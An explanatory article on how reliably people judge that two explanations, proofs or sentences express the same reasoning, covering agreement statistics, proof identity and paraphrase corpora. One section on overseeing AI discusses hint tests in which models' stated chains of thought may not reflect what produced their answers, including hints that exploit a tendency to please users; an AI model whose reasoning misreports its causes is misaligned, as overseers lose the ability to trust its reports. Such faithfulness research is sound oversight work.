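# How reliably can people judge that two explanations express the same reasoning?

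## What it means to judge two explanations the same

People often have to decide whether two explanations give the same reasoning in different words. Teachers do this when they mark a worked answer against a key, researchers when they sort volunteers' written reasons for a choice, and AI developers when they compare a language model's written reasoning with an account of how the problem should be solved. The reliability of these judgments depends partly on who makes them and partly on what "the same" means, because even in ordinary cases two explanations can be the same in one sense and different in another.

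Take the question "Is a whale a fish?" and the answer "No". Here are three rationales for it, a rationale being a text that gives the reasons for an answer, label or decision:

- *Air:* A whale breathes air, and fish do not.
- *Lungs:* Cetaceans must surface to fill their lungs; creatures with gills can stay below.
- *Milk:* A whale suckles its young, and fish do not.

The milk rationale repeats six of the eight words in the air rationale, in the same order, while the lungs rationale shares none of them. The air and milk rationales are therefore very similar on the surface (in wording, notation, layout or topic), and the lungs rationale differs from both.

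The rationales pair up differently when compared by their grounds. Two explanations have the same grounds if they support the conclusion with the same considerations, used in the same way. The air and lungs rationales have the same grounds because both rely on how the animal breathes. Lungfish are fish, and some of them drown if they cannot come up for air. Anyone who learns this has to revise both the air and lungs rationales but can keep the milk rationale unchanged.

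Two texts have the same content when they say the same thing, whatever their wording. In one respect, this is stricter than sharing grounds. "Whales take in air, unlike fish" has the same content as the air rationale. The lungs rationale also mentions surfacing and gills, so it shares the air rationale's grounds but not quite its content. Two explanations can list the same facts without sharing grounds, because a fact can support the conclusion in one and be an aside in the other. The judgment also depends on how finely the judge distinguishes reasons. A zoologist might say that all three rationales point to mammalian traits and so give the same reason. Logicians and philosophers have proposed formal criteria for where to draw the line, but everyday judges mostly rely on intuition.

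None of this settles what caused the answer. Most adults who say whales are not fish because they breathe air probably learned as children that whales are not fish and found the reason later. Miller (2017) distinguishes justification from explanation in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a review of research on how people explain things. A justification tells why a decision is good and need not describe how anyone reached it. Tan (2022), in *On the Diversity and Limits of Human Explanations*, cites classic psychological work which found that people's reports of their own mental processes can be highly inaccurate, and a study of admissions in which people used legitimate information to justify preferences based on race. Two admissions officers could therefore give the same reasons for a rejection when only one of them had decided for those reasons.

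Real annotations also show that people can agree on a label, or on which words matter, for different reasons. In natural language inference, annotators read a premise and a hypothesis and label the hypothesis as following from the premise, contradicting it, or neither. Some datasets also ask them to highlight the words that mattered and explain their label. *LiTEx* (2025) describes an item where two annotators highlighted the same words, "sweatshirt" and "tank top". One explained that people do not usually wear the two together, and the other that nobody wears a tank top in Alaska. Of 1,002 items, each with three explanations of the same label, 61.2% had explanations from more than one of eight categories of reasoning. This is only a rough guide to how often the grounds differ, because the writers were explaining a label that others had already chosen, and because the categories are broad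 (one is "factual knowledge"), so two explanations in the same category can rest on different facts. In *Agree, Disagree, Explain* (2025), Hong, Chen and colleagues found that similar reasoning can also lead to different labels. Two annotators both pointed to something the premise did not mention, but one called the pair neutral and the other called it a contradiction.

### Why explanations can differ without conflict

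The air and milk rationales are different but compatible. Explanations leave most things out because a cause is typically one part of a larger set of conditions that together produce the result, and other sets of conditions could have produced it too (Heck, 2026, *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*). A complete explanation would have to cover them all. Miller reports that people seldom expect a complete explanation, and that they pick one or two causes out of a very long list. *Properties and Challenges of LLM-Generated Explanations* (2024) distinguishes this kind of omission from another, in which speakers skip whatever they assume the listener already knows. For example, someone who gives the air rationale assumes the listener knows that how an animal breathes has some bearing on what kind of animal it is.

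What a person picks also depends on which question they think they are answering. Miller gives the example "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" "Because she was hot" is a good answer if the listener wonders why she did not leave the door closed, but not if the listener wonders why she did not turn on the air conditioning, because being hot would explain either act. Another of his examples, "Why does this pen contain ink?", can be answered correctly in four ways that have almost nothing in common: the material keeps the ink from leaking, pens by definition contain ink, somebody filled it, or pens are for writing.

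Researchers who collect explanations add to the variety, often without meaning to. The question "Why does this text have this label?" is too open for most annotators, so each project asks a narrower one, as Tan shows. For film reviews, one team asked for the most important words that would tell someone to see the film, and another asked for all the words that reflected the sentiment. Two annotators given these different instructions can mark different words even if they read the review the same way.

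This makes a missing consideration hard to interpret. If only one rationale mentions gills, the other writer may have reasoned differently, or may have thought gills too obvious to mention. A judge can fill the gap, at the risk of supplying reasoning the writer never had. Or the judge can consider only what is written, as the annotators for *LiTEx* did, and then count some mere omissions as differences. Explanations can also differ without conflicting. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), which looks for rival explanations of how neural networks compute, first fixes both the goal of the explanation and its level of abstraction, since explanations that differ on either are often compatible.

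### Comparing a model's reasoning with a reference

The same judgment is now used to oversee AI systems. Language models often write out a chain of thought before they answer, or explain the answer afterwards. An overseer compares this stated reasoning with a reference, which may be an expert's solution or a description of what is known to have caused the answer, and decides whether the two match. A match with an expert's solution suggests that the model has stated grounds an expert would accept, but it doesn't show that those grounds produced the answer. If the reference is a known cause, such as a hint that testers put in the prompt and that changed the answer, the comparison helps assess faithfulness, meaning how far the stated reasoning reflects what produced the answer. People can't read thousands of these texts by hand, so the judge is often itself a language model. The choice of judge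 can greatly change the result. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports a hint test on 12 models in which one automated pipeline classed the reasoning as faithful in 97.3% of the cases where a hint had played on the model's tendency to please the user, while a second judge, the model Claude Sonnet 4, classed it as faithful in 53.9% of the same cases. At least one judge must have missed the true rate by more than 20 percentage points, but the gap doesn't show which, and the researchers had no hand-labelled answers at that scale.

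### Measuring agreement

When there are no known right answers, the usual check is to have two raters label the same items independently and measure how often they agree. The share of items given the same label by both raters is called percentage agreement, the simplest measure of inter-annotator agreement. It is easy to misread because some agreement happens by chance. Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, point out that two people labelling at random will agree on half the items if there are two labels and on a third if there are three. They will agree more often if both favour the same label.

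Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often the two raters would agree if each assigned labels at random but at their own usual rates. Multiplying the two raters' rates for each label and adding the products gives this figure. The bottom of the fraction is the most agreement possible beyond chance, and the top is how much of it the raters achieved. The result is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at chance level, and negative for agreement below chance.

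Suppose two raters judge two sets of 100 pairs of explanations, labeling each pair "same" or "different". In the first set, each rater uses each label 50 times. In the second, each rater says "same" 95 times. The counts for the second set come from *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* (Shankar and Bangdiwala, 2014).

| | Balanced labels | 95% "same" |
|---|---|---|
| Both say "same" | 40 | 90 |
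| Both say "different" | 40 | 0 |
| Raters split | 20 | 10 |
| Observed agreement | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Expected agreement | 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50 | 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905 |
| Kappa | 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.60 | −0.005 / 0.095 ≈ −0.05 |

The raters with the higher percentage agreement have the lower kappa, and it is below zero. Some statisticians call this a paradox and blame the measure. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model* argues that when nearly all the items do belong to one class, skilled raters will label them that way, and the kappa calculation attributes their agreement to chance. It also objects that kappa is calculated as though raters guessed on every item, which real raters do not do. Artstein and Poesio defend the low figure. When one label dominates, a rater who hardly looks at the items will agree with almost anyone,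 so evidence that raters can tell the items apart has to come from the rare label. They show that when both the rare label and disagreements are uncommon, kappa is close to the share of one rater's rare-label items that the other rater labelled the same way. In the right-hand column that share is zero out of five. For comparing explanations their defence seems stronger, at least where the rare label is "different" and the purpose is to find mismatches.

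When labels are unbalanced, kappa depends on a handful of items and can be either high or low. In *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*, Kowalska, Holz and colleagues (2026) analysed data from two veterinary examiners who judged whether dogs' eyes were sound enough for breeding. On 60 left eyes, the examiners agreed 88% of the time, and kappa was 0.18. Artificially rebalancing the labels while keeping agreement at 88% raised kappa to 0.77. Yet on 58 right eyes, again nearly all sound, kappa was 0.91 because the examiners agreed on six of the seven eyes that either of them had failed. Kowalska and colleagues recommend reporting agreement on each label separately. For the left eyes, this gives 94% on "yes" and 22% on "no", which is more informative than either 88% or 0.18.

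Automated judges show the same kind of gap. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), two automated classifiers of chain-of-thought faithfulness agreed on 70.7% of cases with one type of hint, with a kappa of 0.36. Across all hint types, kappa ranged from 0.06 to 0.42.

Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to more than two raters, and Krippendorff's alpha also handles missing ratings and can count some disagreements as worse than others. James (2026) warns in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to these measures, that scores from different measures are not always comparable. The verbal labels for scores are even less consistent, and Artstein and Poesio call the choice of a threshold "little more than a black art". On a scale common in medicine, 0.60 is the border between "moderate" and "substantial" agreement. Computational linguists adopted a convention from content analysis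 in which scores below 0.67 don't support even tentative conclusions and good reliability starts at 0.8.

### From agreement to accuracy

A reader who sees "80% agreement" may want to know how often the raters were right. Agreement gives an answer only with some help from assumptions. Suppose that every pair has a true label, that there are two labels, that both raters are right with the same probability p on every pair, and that their errors are independent. They agree when both are right, which has probability p², and also when both are wrong, which has probability (1 − p)², since with two labels there is only one way to be wrong. So

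agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

and, solving for p,

p = (1 + √(2 × agreement − 1)) / 2

With agreement of 0.80, the square root of 0.60 is about 0.775 and p is about 0.89, so each rater is right about 89% of the time. Both are right on roughly 79% of the pairs and both wrong on a little over 1%, so a label they agree on is almost always correct. The equation has a second solution, p of about 0.11, in which each rater is wrong about 89% of the time. They would agree just as often, so we need outside knowledge to rule this solution out.

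Independence is the assumption most likely to fail here. If both raters take shared wording for shared reasoning, they will make the same mistakes on the same pairs, and every shared mistake will count as agreement. Without independence, 80% agreement is compatible with a wide range of accuracies. Two equally accurate raters who disagree on 20% of pairs are each wrong on half of those, so neither can be right on more than 90% of all pairs. If they also make the same mistake on another 20% of pairs, their accuracy falls to 70% while agreement stays at 80%. Uneven difficulty has a similar effect, even when the raters never influence each other. If both raters are always right on the easier half of the pairs and each is right 60% of the time on the other half, they will agree on 76% of pairs. The formula then gives an accuracy of 86%, although their true accuracy is 80%.

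A single accuracy figure can also hide a failure to detect mismatches, which are the cases that matter. If 95% of the pairs in a set match, a rater who says "same" at random 95% of the time will be right on 90.5% of the pairs but catch only one mismatch in twenty. And if "same grounds" has no settled meaning at the level of detail in question, there is no true label for p to refer to, so the formula can't estimate anything.

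Reliability is how far repeated or independent judgments give the same result. It differs from validity, which is how far a measure captures what it is meant to capture. Artstein and Poesio write that good agreement "cannot ensure validity", because two observers can share a prejudice. They also list ways in which projects inflate agreement without noticing, such as letting annotators discuss hard cases or hiring long-standing collaborators who know what the study is for. James adds that oversimplified guidelines and tight deadlines can also inflate agreement, and notes that low agreement can reflect real ambiguity in the items rather than careless work.

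If we tell two raters to compare the three whale rationales and call a pair "same" whenever most of the words match, they will mark the air and milk rationales as the same and the other two pairs as different. They agree perfectly, so kappa is 1, but they are right about only one of the three pairs when judged on whether the grounds are the same.

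## Theories of when two arguments or proofs are the same

Anyone comparing the whale rationales has to guess what their writers left unsaid. A fully formal mathematical proof, by contrast, spells out every step, and a computer can check it. If there is a criterion for when two pieces of reasoning are the same, we should expect to find it for such proofs. Logicians have proposed several criteria but have not agreed on one.

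Logicians call the question of when two proofs are the same the problem of proof identity. David Hilbert raised it in 1900, while preparing the Paris lecture known for its list of 23 open problems, in a notebook draft of a 24th that he left out of the lecture. He wanted criteria for the simplicity of proofs and a general theory of proof methods. He wrote that someone with two proofs of a theorem "must not rest" before reducing one to the other or finding out which different premises they use. Straßburger's *The Problem of Proof Identity* translates the note and points out that mathematicians know when two groups or two topological spaces are the same, but have no such account for proofs.

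A useful criterion for when two proofs are the same has to be stricter than proving the same theorem but looser than having identical text. Otherwise, either no theorem could have more than one proof, or renaming a variable would produce a new one. *When are two algorithms the same?* (2025) explains that the same problem arises for computer programs. A fast program and one that tries every possibility can give identical outputs by different methods, while adding a comment to a program changes its text but not its method.

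### Two proofs that there are infinitely many primes

Euclid's proof starts from the assumption that some finite list contains every prime. Multiplying the listed primes together and adding 1 gives a new number. Its smallest factor greater than 1 is prime, so that factor should be on the list. But then it divides both the product and the product plus 1, and no number greater than 1 divides two consecutive whole numbers. The list must therefore have missed a prime.

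Hillel Furstenberg's 1955 proof that there are infinitely many primes uses topology, a branch of mathematics that works with "open" and "closed" sets. In the proof, a set of whole numbers, which may include negative ones, is open if it is empty or consists of one or more arithmetic progressions that run forever in both directions, such as …, −4, 1, 6, 11, …. A set is closed if the numbers outside it form an open set. The multiples of any prime form a closed set, because the other numbers form progressions, one for each nonzero remainder on division by that prime. In topology, finitely many closed sets together make a closed set. So if there were only finitely many primes, the multiples of all of them would together form a closed set. The only numbers outside it are 1 and −1, so they would have to form an open set. But they can't, because every non-empty open set contains an entire progression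 and is therefore infinite.

A third proof, which Christian Goldbach gave in 1730, uses the sequence 3, 5, 17, 257 and so on, in which you get the next number by subtracting 1, squaring the result and adding 1. No two of these numbers share a prime factor, so each has at least one new prime factor, and there must be infinitely many primes. Goldbach's proof resembles Euclid's in that both build numbers that must have new prime factors. Furstenberg's proof seems to have little in common with either.

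### Mutual entailment

Two reasons can entail each other and still be different grounds for a conclusion. Suppose two people conclude that 738 is divisible by 3. One notes that its digits add up to a multiple of 9, and the other that 738 is 9 times 82. These reasons are equivalent, because a whole number is a multiple of 9 exactly when its digits add up to a multiple of 9. Yet someone who came to doubt this rule about digits would lose only the first reason. Mutual entailment is therefore too coarse a criterion for shared grounds, although it ignores wording, as a criterion should. Researchers also use entailment as an automatic test of whether two texts say the same thing.

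In mathematics, the criterion hardly distinguishes any proofs from one another. The general facts that Euclid and Furstenberg rely on are all theorems, so they follow from the axioms of mathematics alone. Given those axioms, any theorem entails any other. So the two proofs rest on equivalent premises, but by the same reasoning, so do a proof about primes and a proof about knots. Under weaker background assumptions, some of these premises would no longer be equivalent, but the verdict would then depend on which assumptions the judge chose.

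### Reduction to a normal form

In 1971 the logician Dag Prawitz proposed that two formal proofs represent the same argument if they have the same normal form, the proof that remains after removing all detours. A typical detour is proving a general lemma and then applying it once. Removing it means replacing the use of the lemma with the relevant part of its proof.

Nikolaou (2026), in *How Far Apart Are Two Proofs?*, gives an example in which comparing normal forms works perfectly. He built a small proof checker and wrote Euclid's argument in it twice, once as a direct proof by contradiction and once as a lemma ("every finite set of primes misses one") followed by a corollary. The two versions reduced to the same normal form, apart from variable names. Before reduction, they had a similarity score of 0.512, based on the number of edits needed to turn one into the other, where 1 means identical.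 Euclid's and Furstenberg's proofs scored 0.514 on the same measure.

Reduction can also remove the idea that made a proof distinctive. Furstenberg's topology enters through general lemmas, and Straßburger reports that eliminating them leaves Euclid's proof. In Nikolaou's checker, the two normal forms had a similarity of only 0.552, because he had supplied the topological lemmas as building blocks that reduction did not expand. The result therefore depends on which lemmas count as part of the proof. Expanding every lemma can be impossible in practice, because some proofs that fit on a page would be larger than the universe without lemmas. *Proof Nets and the Identity of Proofs* makes a related objection. Formal proofs correspond to programs, and reducing a proof corresponds to running the program, so this criterion amounts to equating programs that give the same outputs, however much their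 efficiency differs.

Classical logic, the logic of ordinary mathematics, creates a more serious problem. Its rules let us join any two proofs of the same theorem into a single proof with a pointless detour through an unrelated statement. Removing the detour in one way leaves the first proof, and removing it in another way leaves the second. If removing a detour never changes which proof we have, then all proofs of the same theorem are the same. Straßburger describes this collapse algebraically. Proofs in intuitionistic logic, which does not assume that every statement is either true or false, form a well-behaved algebra, but adding classical negation to it in the obvious way makes all proofs with the same premise and conclusion equal. Logicians can prevent this by giving up some of the equations they would like to keep, but they disagree about which.

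Joachim Lambek suggested judging whether two proofs are the same by comparing how far each generalises. For example, we can infer p from "p and p" by taking either the left half or the right half. If the halves are instead different statements, p and q, taking the left half gives p and taking the right half gives q, so the two inferences are different. Comparing normal forms gives the same result in this case, which *Generality of Proofs and its Brauerian Representation* discusses. According to Došen's *Identity of Proofs Based on Normalization and Generality*, the two criteria agree only for limited fragments of logic, and generality seems more promising for classical logic.

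Another approach discards the order of the steps and keeps a graph of how the parts of a proof connect. Straßburger applies it to five formal proofs that are written in different notations and look nothing alike. All five use a statement A once to obtain B and again to obtain C, then use B and C to obtain D, and they all have the same graph. When he wrote, the method solved the problem only for propositional logic, which cannot express "for every number" and so cannot state Euclid's theorem. He also left open whether such a graph could capture the mathematical idea behind a proof. Alama (2014) later approached the question with automated theorem provers in *Proof identity for mere mortals*, and Pistone (2021) argued for a criterion based on a different mathematical interpretation of the rules in *A New Conjecture about Identity of Proofs*.

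### Key ideas and earlier results

Mathematicians often say that two proofs are the same when they share a key idea. One way to test for this is to compare the concepts and earlier results that the proofs use. Nikolaou did this using Lean, a system for writing and checking formal proofs, and Mathlib, its large library of mathematics. He compared 19 proofs of three theorems on 18 measures. The table gives the scores for four proofs that there are infinitely many primes, each compared with the direct version of Euclid's proof. A score of 1 means no difference on that measure.

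| What the measure compares | Euclid as lemma and corollary | Euclid in finer steps | Goldbach | Furstenberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source text, by edits | 0.34 | 0.59 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| Source text, by compression | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.32 | 0.10 |
| Full formal proof, by edits | 0.46 | 0.69 | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| Normal form, by edits | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.30 |
| Normal form, by compression | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.17 |
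| Length of normal form | 0.95 | 0.47 | 0.79 | 0.43 |
| Mix of logical steps | 0.95 | 0.47 | 0.79 | 0.35 |
| Reduction path between the proofs | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Definitions used | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.57 | 0.20 |
| Algebraic and topological structures used | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Kinds of object reasoned about | 0.93 | 0.29 | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| Areas of the library used | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.79 | 0.61 |
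| Theorems cited directly | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.36 | 0.09 |
| Everything the proof depends on | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.70 |
| The same, including links between results | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.82 |
| Axioms | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Strictest identity test passed | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Lean's own test of equality | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Most of these measures put Furstenberg's proof furthest from Euclid's. The normal-form scores for Furstenberg's proof are rough because the reduction did not finish. The two versions of Euclid's proof that had identical normal forms in the small checker have different ones in Lean. Lean users mostly write commands that generate the formal proof, and different commands for the same step can produce different formal structures. None of the three pairs that Nikolaou had set up as "the same" had matching normal forms.

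Lean's own test gives every pair a 1 because of a design principle called proof irrelevance, under which any two checked proofs of the same statement count as equal. This is the first of the two simple answers that proof theorists reject, but it is convenient for building on earlier work, since replacing one proof of a theorem with another does not affect later results.

The dependency rows show that the overlap between two proofs depends heavily on whether indirect dependencies are counted. Euclid's and Furstenberg's proofs share 9% of the theorems that either cites directly, but 70% of everything that either depends on, directly or indirectly. Euclid's proof shares almost the same proportion, 71%, with a version of the same argument in finer steps, whose extra detail draws on a different part of the library. It shares only 66% with a proof that simply cites the library's version of Euclid's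 argument.

Nikolaou nevertheless concludes that the measures of everything a proof depends on perform best overall. Their group averages ranked "same" proofs first, "similar" ones second and "dissimilar" ones third for all three theorems. This ranking excluded the versions in finer steps. Nikolaou assigned the groups himself, so the result shows agreement with one mathematician's classification. He has prepared a survey asking mathematicians to rate 51 pairs of proofs, but has no ratings yet.

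Translating two proofs into a formal language can change how similar they appear. In *Beyond Correctness*, Porto (2026) formalised Euclid's proof and a very different one by Leonhard Euler, and both formal versions simply cited the same library theorem. Porto, who tested only five pairs, concludes that the overlap in premises measures the distance between formalisations, and that its relation to the distance between ideas is unknown.

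*AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares proofs written in ordinary language by what they cite. Three AI models proved all 465 propositions of Euclid's *Elements*. For each proposition, a model received the statement and a list of the earlier results, definitions and axioms it could cite, but no human proof. The human proofs used for comparison came from Thomas Heath's English translation. The overlap between two proofs was the number of citations they shared divided by the number that appeared in either. Three runs of Claude Opus 4.6 had an average overlap of about 0.68 with one another and about 0.37 with the human proofs.

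Despite the overlap of 0.37, a model judge that read both proofs classed about 68% of the Opus proofs as following the human route at a different level of detail and 27% as taking a different route. The remaining 5% had exactly the same citations as the human proofs. These figures are from after the models had redone a few faulty proofs. The judge compared key intermediate conclusions and disregarded minor constructions such as drawing a line. Much of the low overlap came from the models citing definitions and axioms that the human proofs leave unstated.

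Two of the researchers checked 18 of the "different route" verdicts and agreed with all of them, though they considered four borderline. They could see the judge's report, which may have influenced them. They did not check any "same route" verdicts, so they could not have found different routes that the judge had missed.

Even proofs that take different routes are often less separate than they look. On average, 47% of the citations that appeared only in the Opus proof were to results on which the human proof ultimately depends. Proposition 18 of Book V, an extreme case, states that if a is to b as c is to d, then a + b is to b as c + d is to d. The human proof argues by contradiction from three earlier theorems, while the Opus proof works directly from the definition of proportion. The two proofs share no citations, but the three theorems belong to the theory built on that definition, so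 whether the proofs share grounds depends on how far back the judge traces their dependencies.

### The same predictions about altered cases

We could instead compare explanations by what they let us predict, regardless of how they work. The air and lungs rationales match by this criterion, since both make wrong predictions about lungfish. The criterion is useful because it shows what a reason commits someone to beyond the case at hand, and some experiments test explanations this way.

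Nikolaou applied a version of this criterion to proofs. A proof that no finite list contains every prime can be run like a program that takes a list of primes and returns a prime missing from it. He ran the proofs in his small checker on all 1,024 lists that can be made from the first ten primes. Euclid's and Furstenberg's proofs returned the same prime for every list. For the list 2, 3, 5, 7, both returned 211, while Goldbach's returned 17. Goldbach's proof matched Euclid's on only 16% of the lists. By this criterion, Euclid's and Furstenberg's proofs are the same, and Goldbach's is different.

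The agreement has a mathematical explanation. Furstenberg's claim that 1 and −1 would form an open set relies on an arithmetic progression that passes through 1 and avoids every multiple of a listed prime. The progression's step is the product of the listed primes, so the next number after 1 is that product plus 1, which is the number Euclid constructs.

But Furstenberg's argument requires only some other number in that progression, without specifying which. When Nikolaou had the program take the number after next, the list 2, 3 gave 13 instead of 7, and the two proofs no longer gave the same result for any list. So the criterion can depend on a detail that the written proof leaves open. It also equates proofs that require very different knowledge, since someone could follow every step of Euclid's proof without knowing what an open set is.

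Whether two proofs match can also depend on which altered cases we test them on. Wagner (2026), in *This proof which is not one*, discusses Augustin-Louis Cauchy's proof that, for solids such as the cube, the number of corners minus the number of edges plus the number of faces is 2. Cauchy moved all the corners onto the plane of one face and kept the edges straight. The philosopher Imre Lakatos's well-known retelling treats the surface as rubber and stretches it flat. This hardly changes the argument for a cube, but the rubber version also suggests a result about curved surfaces, where Cauchy's straight edges don't apply. The two versions therefore match when we test them only on flat-faced solids, but not when we include curved ones.

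### Why experts disagree

Specialists reading the same texts can disagree for this kind of reason. Book II of the *Elements* shows that when a point divides a line into two parts, the square on the whole line equals the squares on the parts plus twice the rectangle they form. A modern reader will probably recognise this as (a + b)² = a² + 2ab + b². Since Sabetai Unguru's 1975 paper, scholars have argued over whether rewriting Greek proofs in algebra preserves them. Wagner reports that mathematicians tend to see the algebraic versions as essentially the same proofs as the originals, while historians tend to see them as essentially different.

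Both can be right because they compare the two versions for different purposes, so further study of the texts would not settle the disagreement. A mathematician who wants to reuse the result can do so from either version, but the algebra would mislead a historian who wants to know how Greek geometers reasoned, because those geometers worked with lines and areas and had no algebraic notation.

Similar disputes arise over new mathematics. Mathematicians often prove known theorems again, as John Dawson discusses in *Why Prove It Again?* (2015), and journal reviewers have to decide whether a new proof is different enough to publish. Wagner describes a dispute over a proof that Kenji Fukaya and Kaoru Ono gave in 1996. After a long online discussion of the proof in 2012, two other mathematicians published a revised version. Fukaya thought it differed only in minor technicalities, but others thought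 the clarifications were too substantial to dismiss. Such judgments affect who gets credit, and an expert may fill a gap without noticing it even though another finds it the main difficulty.

Wagner doubts that any general criterion will work. He suggests treating a proof as a loose network of presentations, which people regard as more or less equivalent depending on the context. Straßburger expects mathematics to supply a criterion eventually. Even if it does, a historian could not use a definition suited to checking software to decide whether algebraic restatements distort Euclid. Nikolaou makes the more practical proposal of reporting a profile of two proofs, including the strictest level at which they coincide, how far apart they are at that level, and whether either depends on the other's main results. A profile keeps information that a single verdict discards, but anyone who needs a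 verdict still has to decide which parts of the profile matter.

Whether Euclid's and Furstenberg's proofs count as the same depends on the purpose of the comparison. Someone who wants a method for finding a missing prime can treat them as the same, while a teacher who wants to know whether a student understands topology cannot. Judges also need to know how much detail counts, or they may mistake Euclid's proof written in finer steps for a different proof. If judges are told only to "mark whether the reasoning is the same", they have to choose a purpose and a level of detail themselves, and two careful judges can then disagree without either being wrong.

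## Annotation studies of sentence paraphrase

For about twenty years, computational linguists have asked annotators to decide whether two sentences mean the same thing, with instructions nearly as vague as "mark whether the reasoning is the same". Judging sentence paraphrases is the simplest form of the task and the one with the most data.

Four collections show the range of results. *Automatically Constructing a Corpus of Sentential Paraphrases* (Dolan and Brockett, 2005) describes the best-known one, the Microsoft Research Paraphrase Corpus. Opusparcus contains film and television subtitles in six languages, and *Annotation of subtitle paraphrases using a new web tool* (Aulamo, Creutz and Sjöblom) analyses its annotators' work. Kanerva, Ginter and colleagues (2021) built the *Finnish Paraphrase Corpus* from subtitles and headlines. *What's Mine becomes Yours* (Wegmann, van den Broek and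 Nguyen, 2024) draws on news interviews, where hosts often restate what a guest has just said.

| Corpus | Source of the pairs | What annotators decided | Labels | Annotators per pair | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | News reports from the same cluster of stories | Whether the sentences, "at a high level", mean the same thing | Yes or no | 2, and a third for ties | 84%, kappa 0.62 |
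| Opusparcus | Subtitles that match the same foreign-language line | Whether the sentences fit the same situation and essentially mean the same thing | 4 grades, plus "trash" | 2 | 60%, kappa 0.46 |
| Finnish | Rival subtitles for one film; headlines about one event | Whether one text could replace the other in any context | 4 grades, plus flags | Usually 1; at least 2 for a 2.5% sample | Kappa 0.41 |
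| News interviews | A guest's remark and the host's reply | Whether the host paraphrases any part of the remark | Yes or no | 3 to 21 | Alpha 0.19 to 0.32 |

Agreement is lower for Opusparcus than for Microsoft mostly because Opusparcus uses a four-grade scale. When Aulamo and colleagues merged the four grades into "paraphrase" and "not a paraphrase", agreement rose to 83% and kappa to 0.66, close to the Microsoft figures. Counting neighbouring grades as agreement raised kappa to 0.81, but this treats "mostly good" and "mostly bad" as the same answer even though the annotators disagree about whether the sentences are paraphrases.

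The published Opusparcus data contain less disagreement than the annotators produced. The team removed about 10% of the pairs, either because an annotator had marked them as trash or because the two annotators' grades were at least two steps apart. According to *Open Subtitles Paraphrase Corpus for Six Languages* (Creutz, 2018), each published test set has about 1,000 pairs that two annotators accepted as paraphrases.

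The Finnish annotators had a 17-page manual and daily meetings, but their kappa with one another was only 0.41. Kanerva and colleagues also report a kappa of 0.62 between each annotator and a consensus that the whole team settled in a meeting. That figure is higher partly because the consensus started from the annotators' own labels, so 0.41 is the relevant figure for the reliability of independent judges. If chance agreement was about the same in both comparisons, two annotators chose identical labels, including flags, only about half the time. They disagreed mainly about how complete a paraphrase was. Whether a pair was a paraphrase at all was rarely in dispute, because annotators had picked most of the candidates by hand and 98% of the pairs in the corpus are paraphrases at least in their context.

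Agreement was lowest for the interviews, even though Wegmann and colleagues gave their annotators 15 minutes of training and kept only the 49% who passed it. The task was also harder, because annotators had to decide whether the host had restated any part of a guest's remark, and those remarks averaged 85 words. In two of the three sets of pairs, contested pairs received extra annotators and so count more heavily in the result. The other set had about 20 annotators for every pair, and its Krippendorff's alpha, which is interpreted much like kappa, was still only 0.32.

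### Pairs with nearly the same words

High word overlap could mislead annotators. *PAWS* (2019), short for "Paraphrase Adversaries from Word Scrambling", tests this with 108,463 sentence pairs built to share most of their words. One method swaps words within a sentence, as in "flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York", an example from *PAWS-X* (2019), a version in six more languages. People filter the results, and five annotators judge each pair.

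Of the pairs made by swapping words in Wikipedia sentences, 88% were not paraphrases. A program trained only on such pairs could learn to answer "different" whenever the word order had changed. So the researchers also translated Wikipedia sentences into another language and back, which tends to reorder the words but keep the meaning. About 95% of the pairs made this way were paraphrases.

Annotators spent about 24 seconds on each label, and they agreed on 92.0% of pairs from the website Quora and 94.7% of pairs from Wikipedia. Chance accounts for much of this agreement, since two people who each answered "different" at random 88% of the time would agree on 79% of pairs. Still, the result suggests that people comparing two short sentences side by side can look past shared wording when a swap clearly reverses who did what or the direction of a flight.

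People have more trouble with pairs that are close in meaning as well as in wording. Michail, Clematide and Opitz (2024) tested this kind of pair for *PARAPHRASUS*, a benchmark for programs that detect paraphrases. They took 338 pairs that earlier annotators had scored between 4 and 5 on a similarity scale from 0 to 5, where only 5 means full equivalence. A researcher in semantics and a student independently labelled each pair as a paraphrase or not. The two disagreed on 56 pairs (83% agreement, kappa 0.63) and settled all but 13 by discussion. The team recorded those 13 as non-paraphrases, reasoning that it is easier to argue that two sentences differ than to prove that they don't.

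Only 109 of the 338 pairs (32%) ended up labelled as paraphrases. The new labels often differed from the old scores. Both annotators sometimes accepted pairs that had scored below 5 and sometimes rejected pairs with a perfect 5. Two people can therefore agree fairly well with each other and still apply a different standard from the people who labelled the same sentences earlier.

Annotators agreed on 83% or 84% of yes-or-no judgments for news sentences, subtitles and these hand-picked close pairs, with kappa between 0.62 and 0.66. The results are this similar partly by chance, because both percentage agreement and kappa depend on the mix of pairs. But they give a reasonable estimate of how well two people will agree when deciding, without much further guidance, whether two sentences mean the same.

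### What divides annotators

Added detail is the most common difficulty. Both Microsoft annotators accepted a pair in which one sentence reported that Charles O. Prince would succeed a Mr. Weill, and the other added that Prince was Weill's "longtime confidant". The second sentence entails the first, but not the other way round. Dolan and Brockett allowed such pairs because requiring entailment in both directions would have left them with practically identical sentences. They let each annotator decide how much extra information was too much. Their annotators rejected a pair about a Mrs. Slough, in which one sentence gave her age at death and the other called her the oldest living American when she died. Another annotator could easily have accepted that pair, since both sentences report how old she was.

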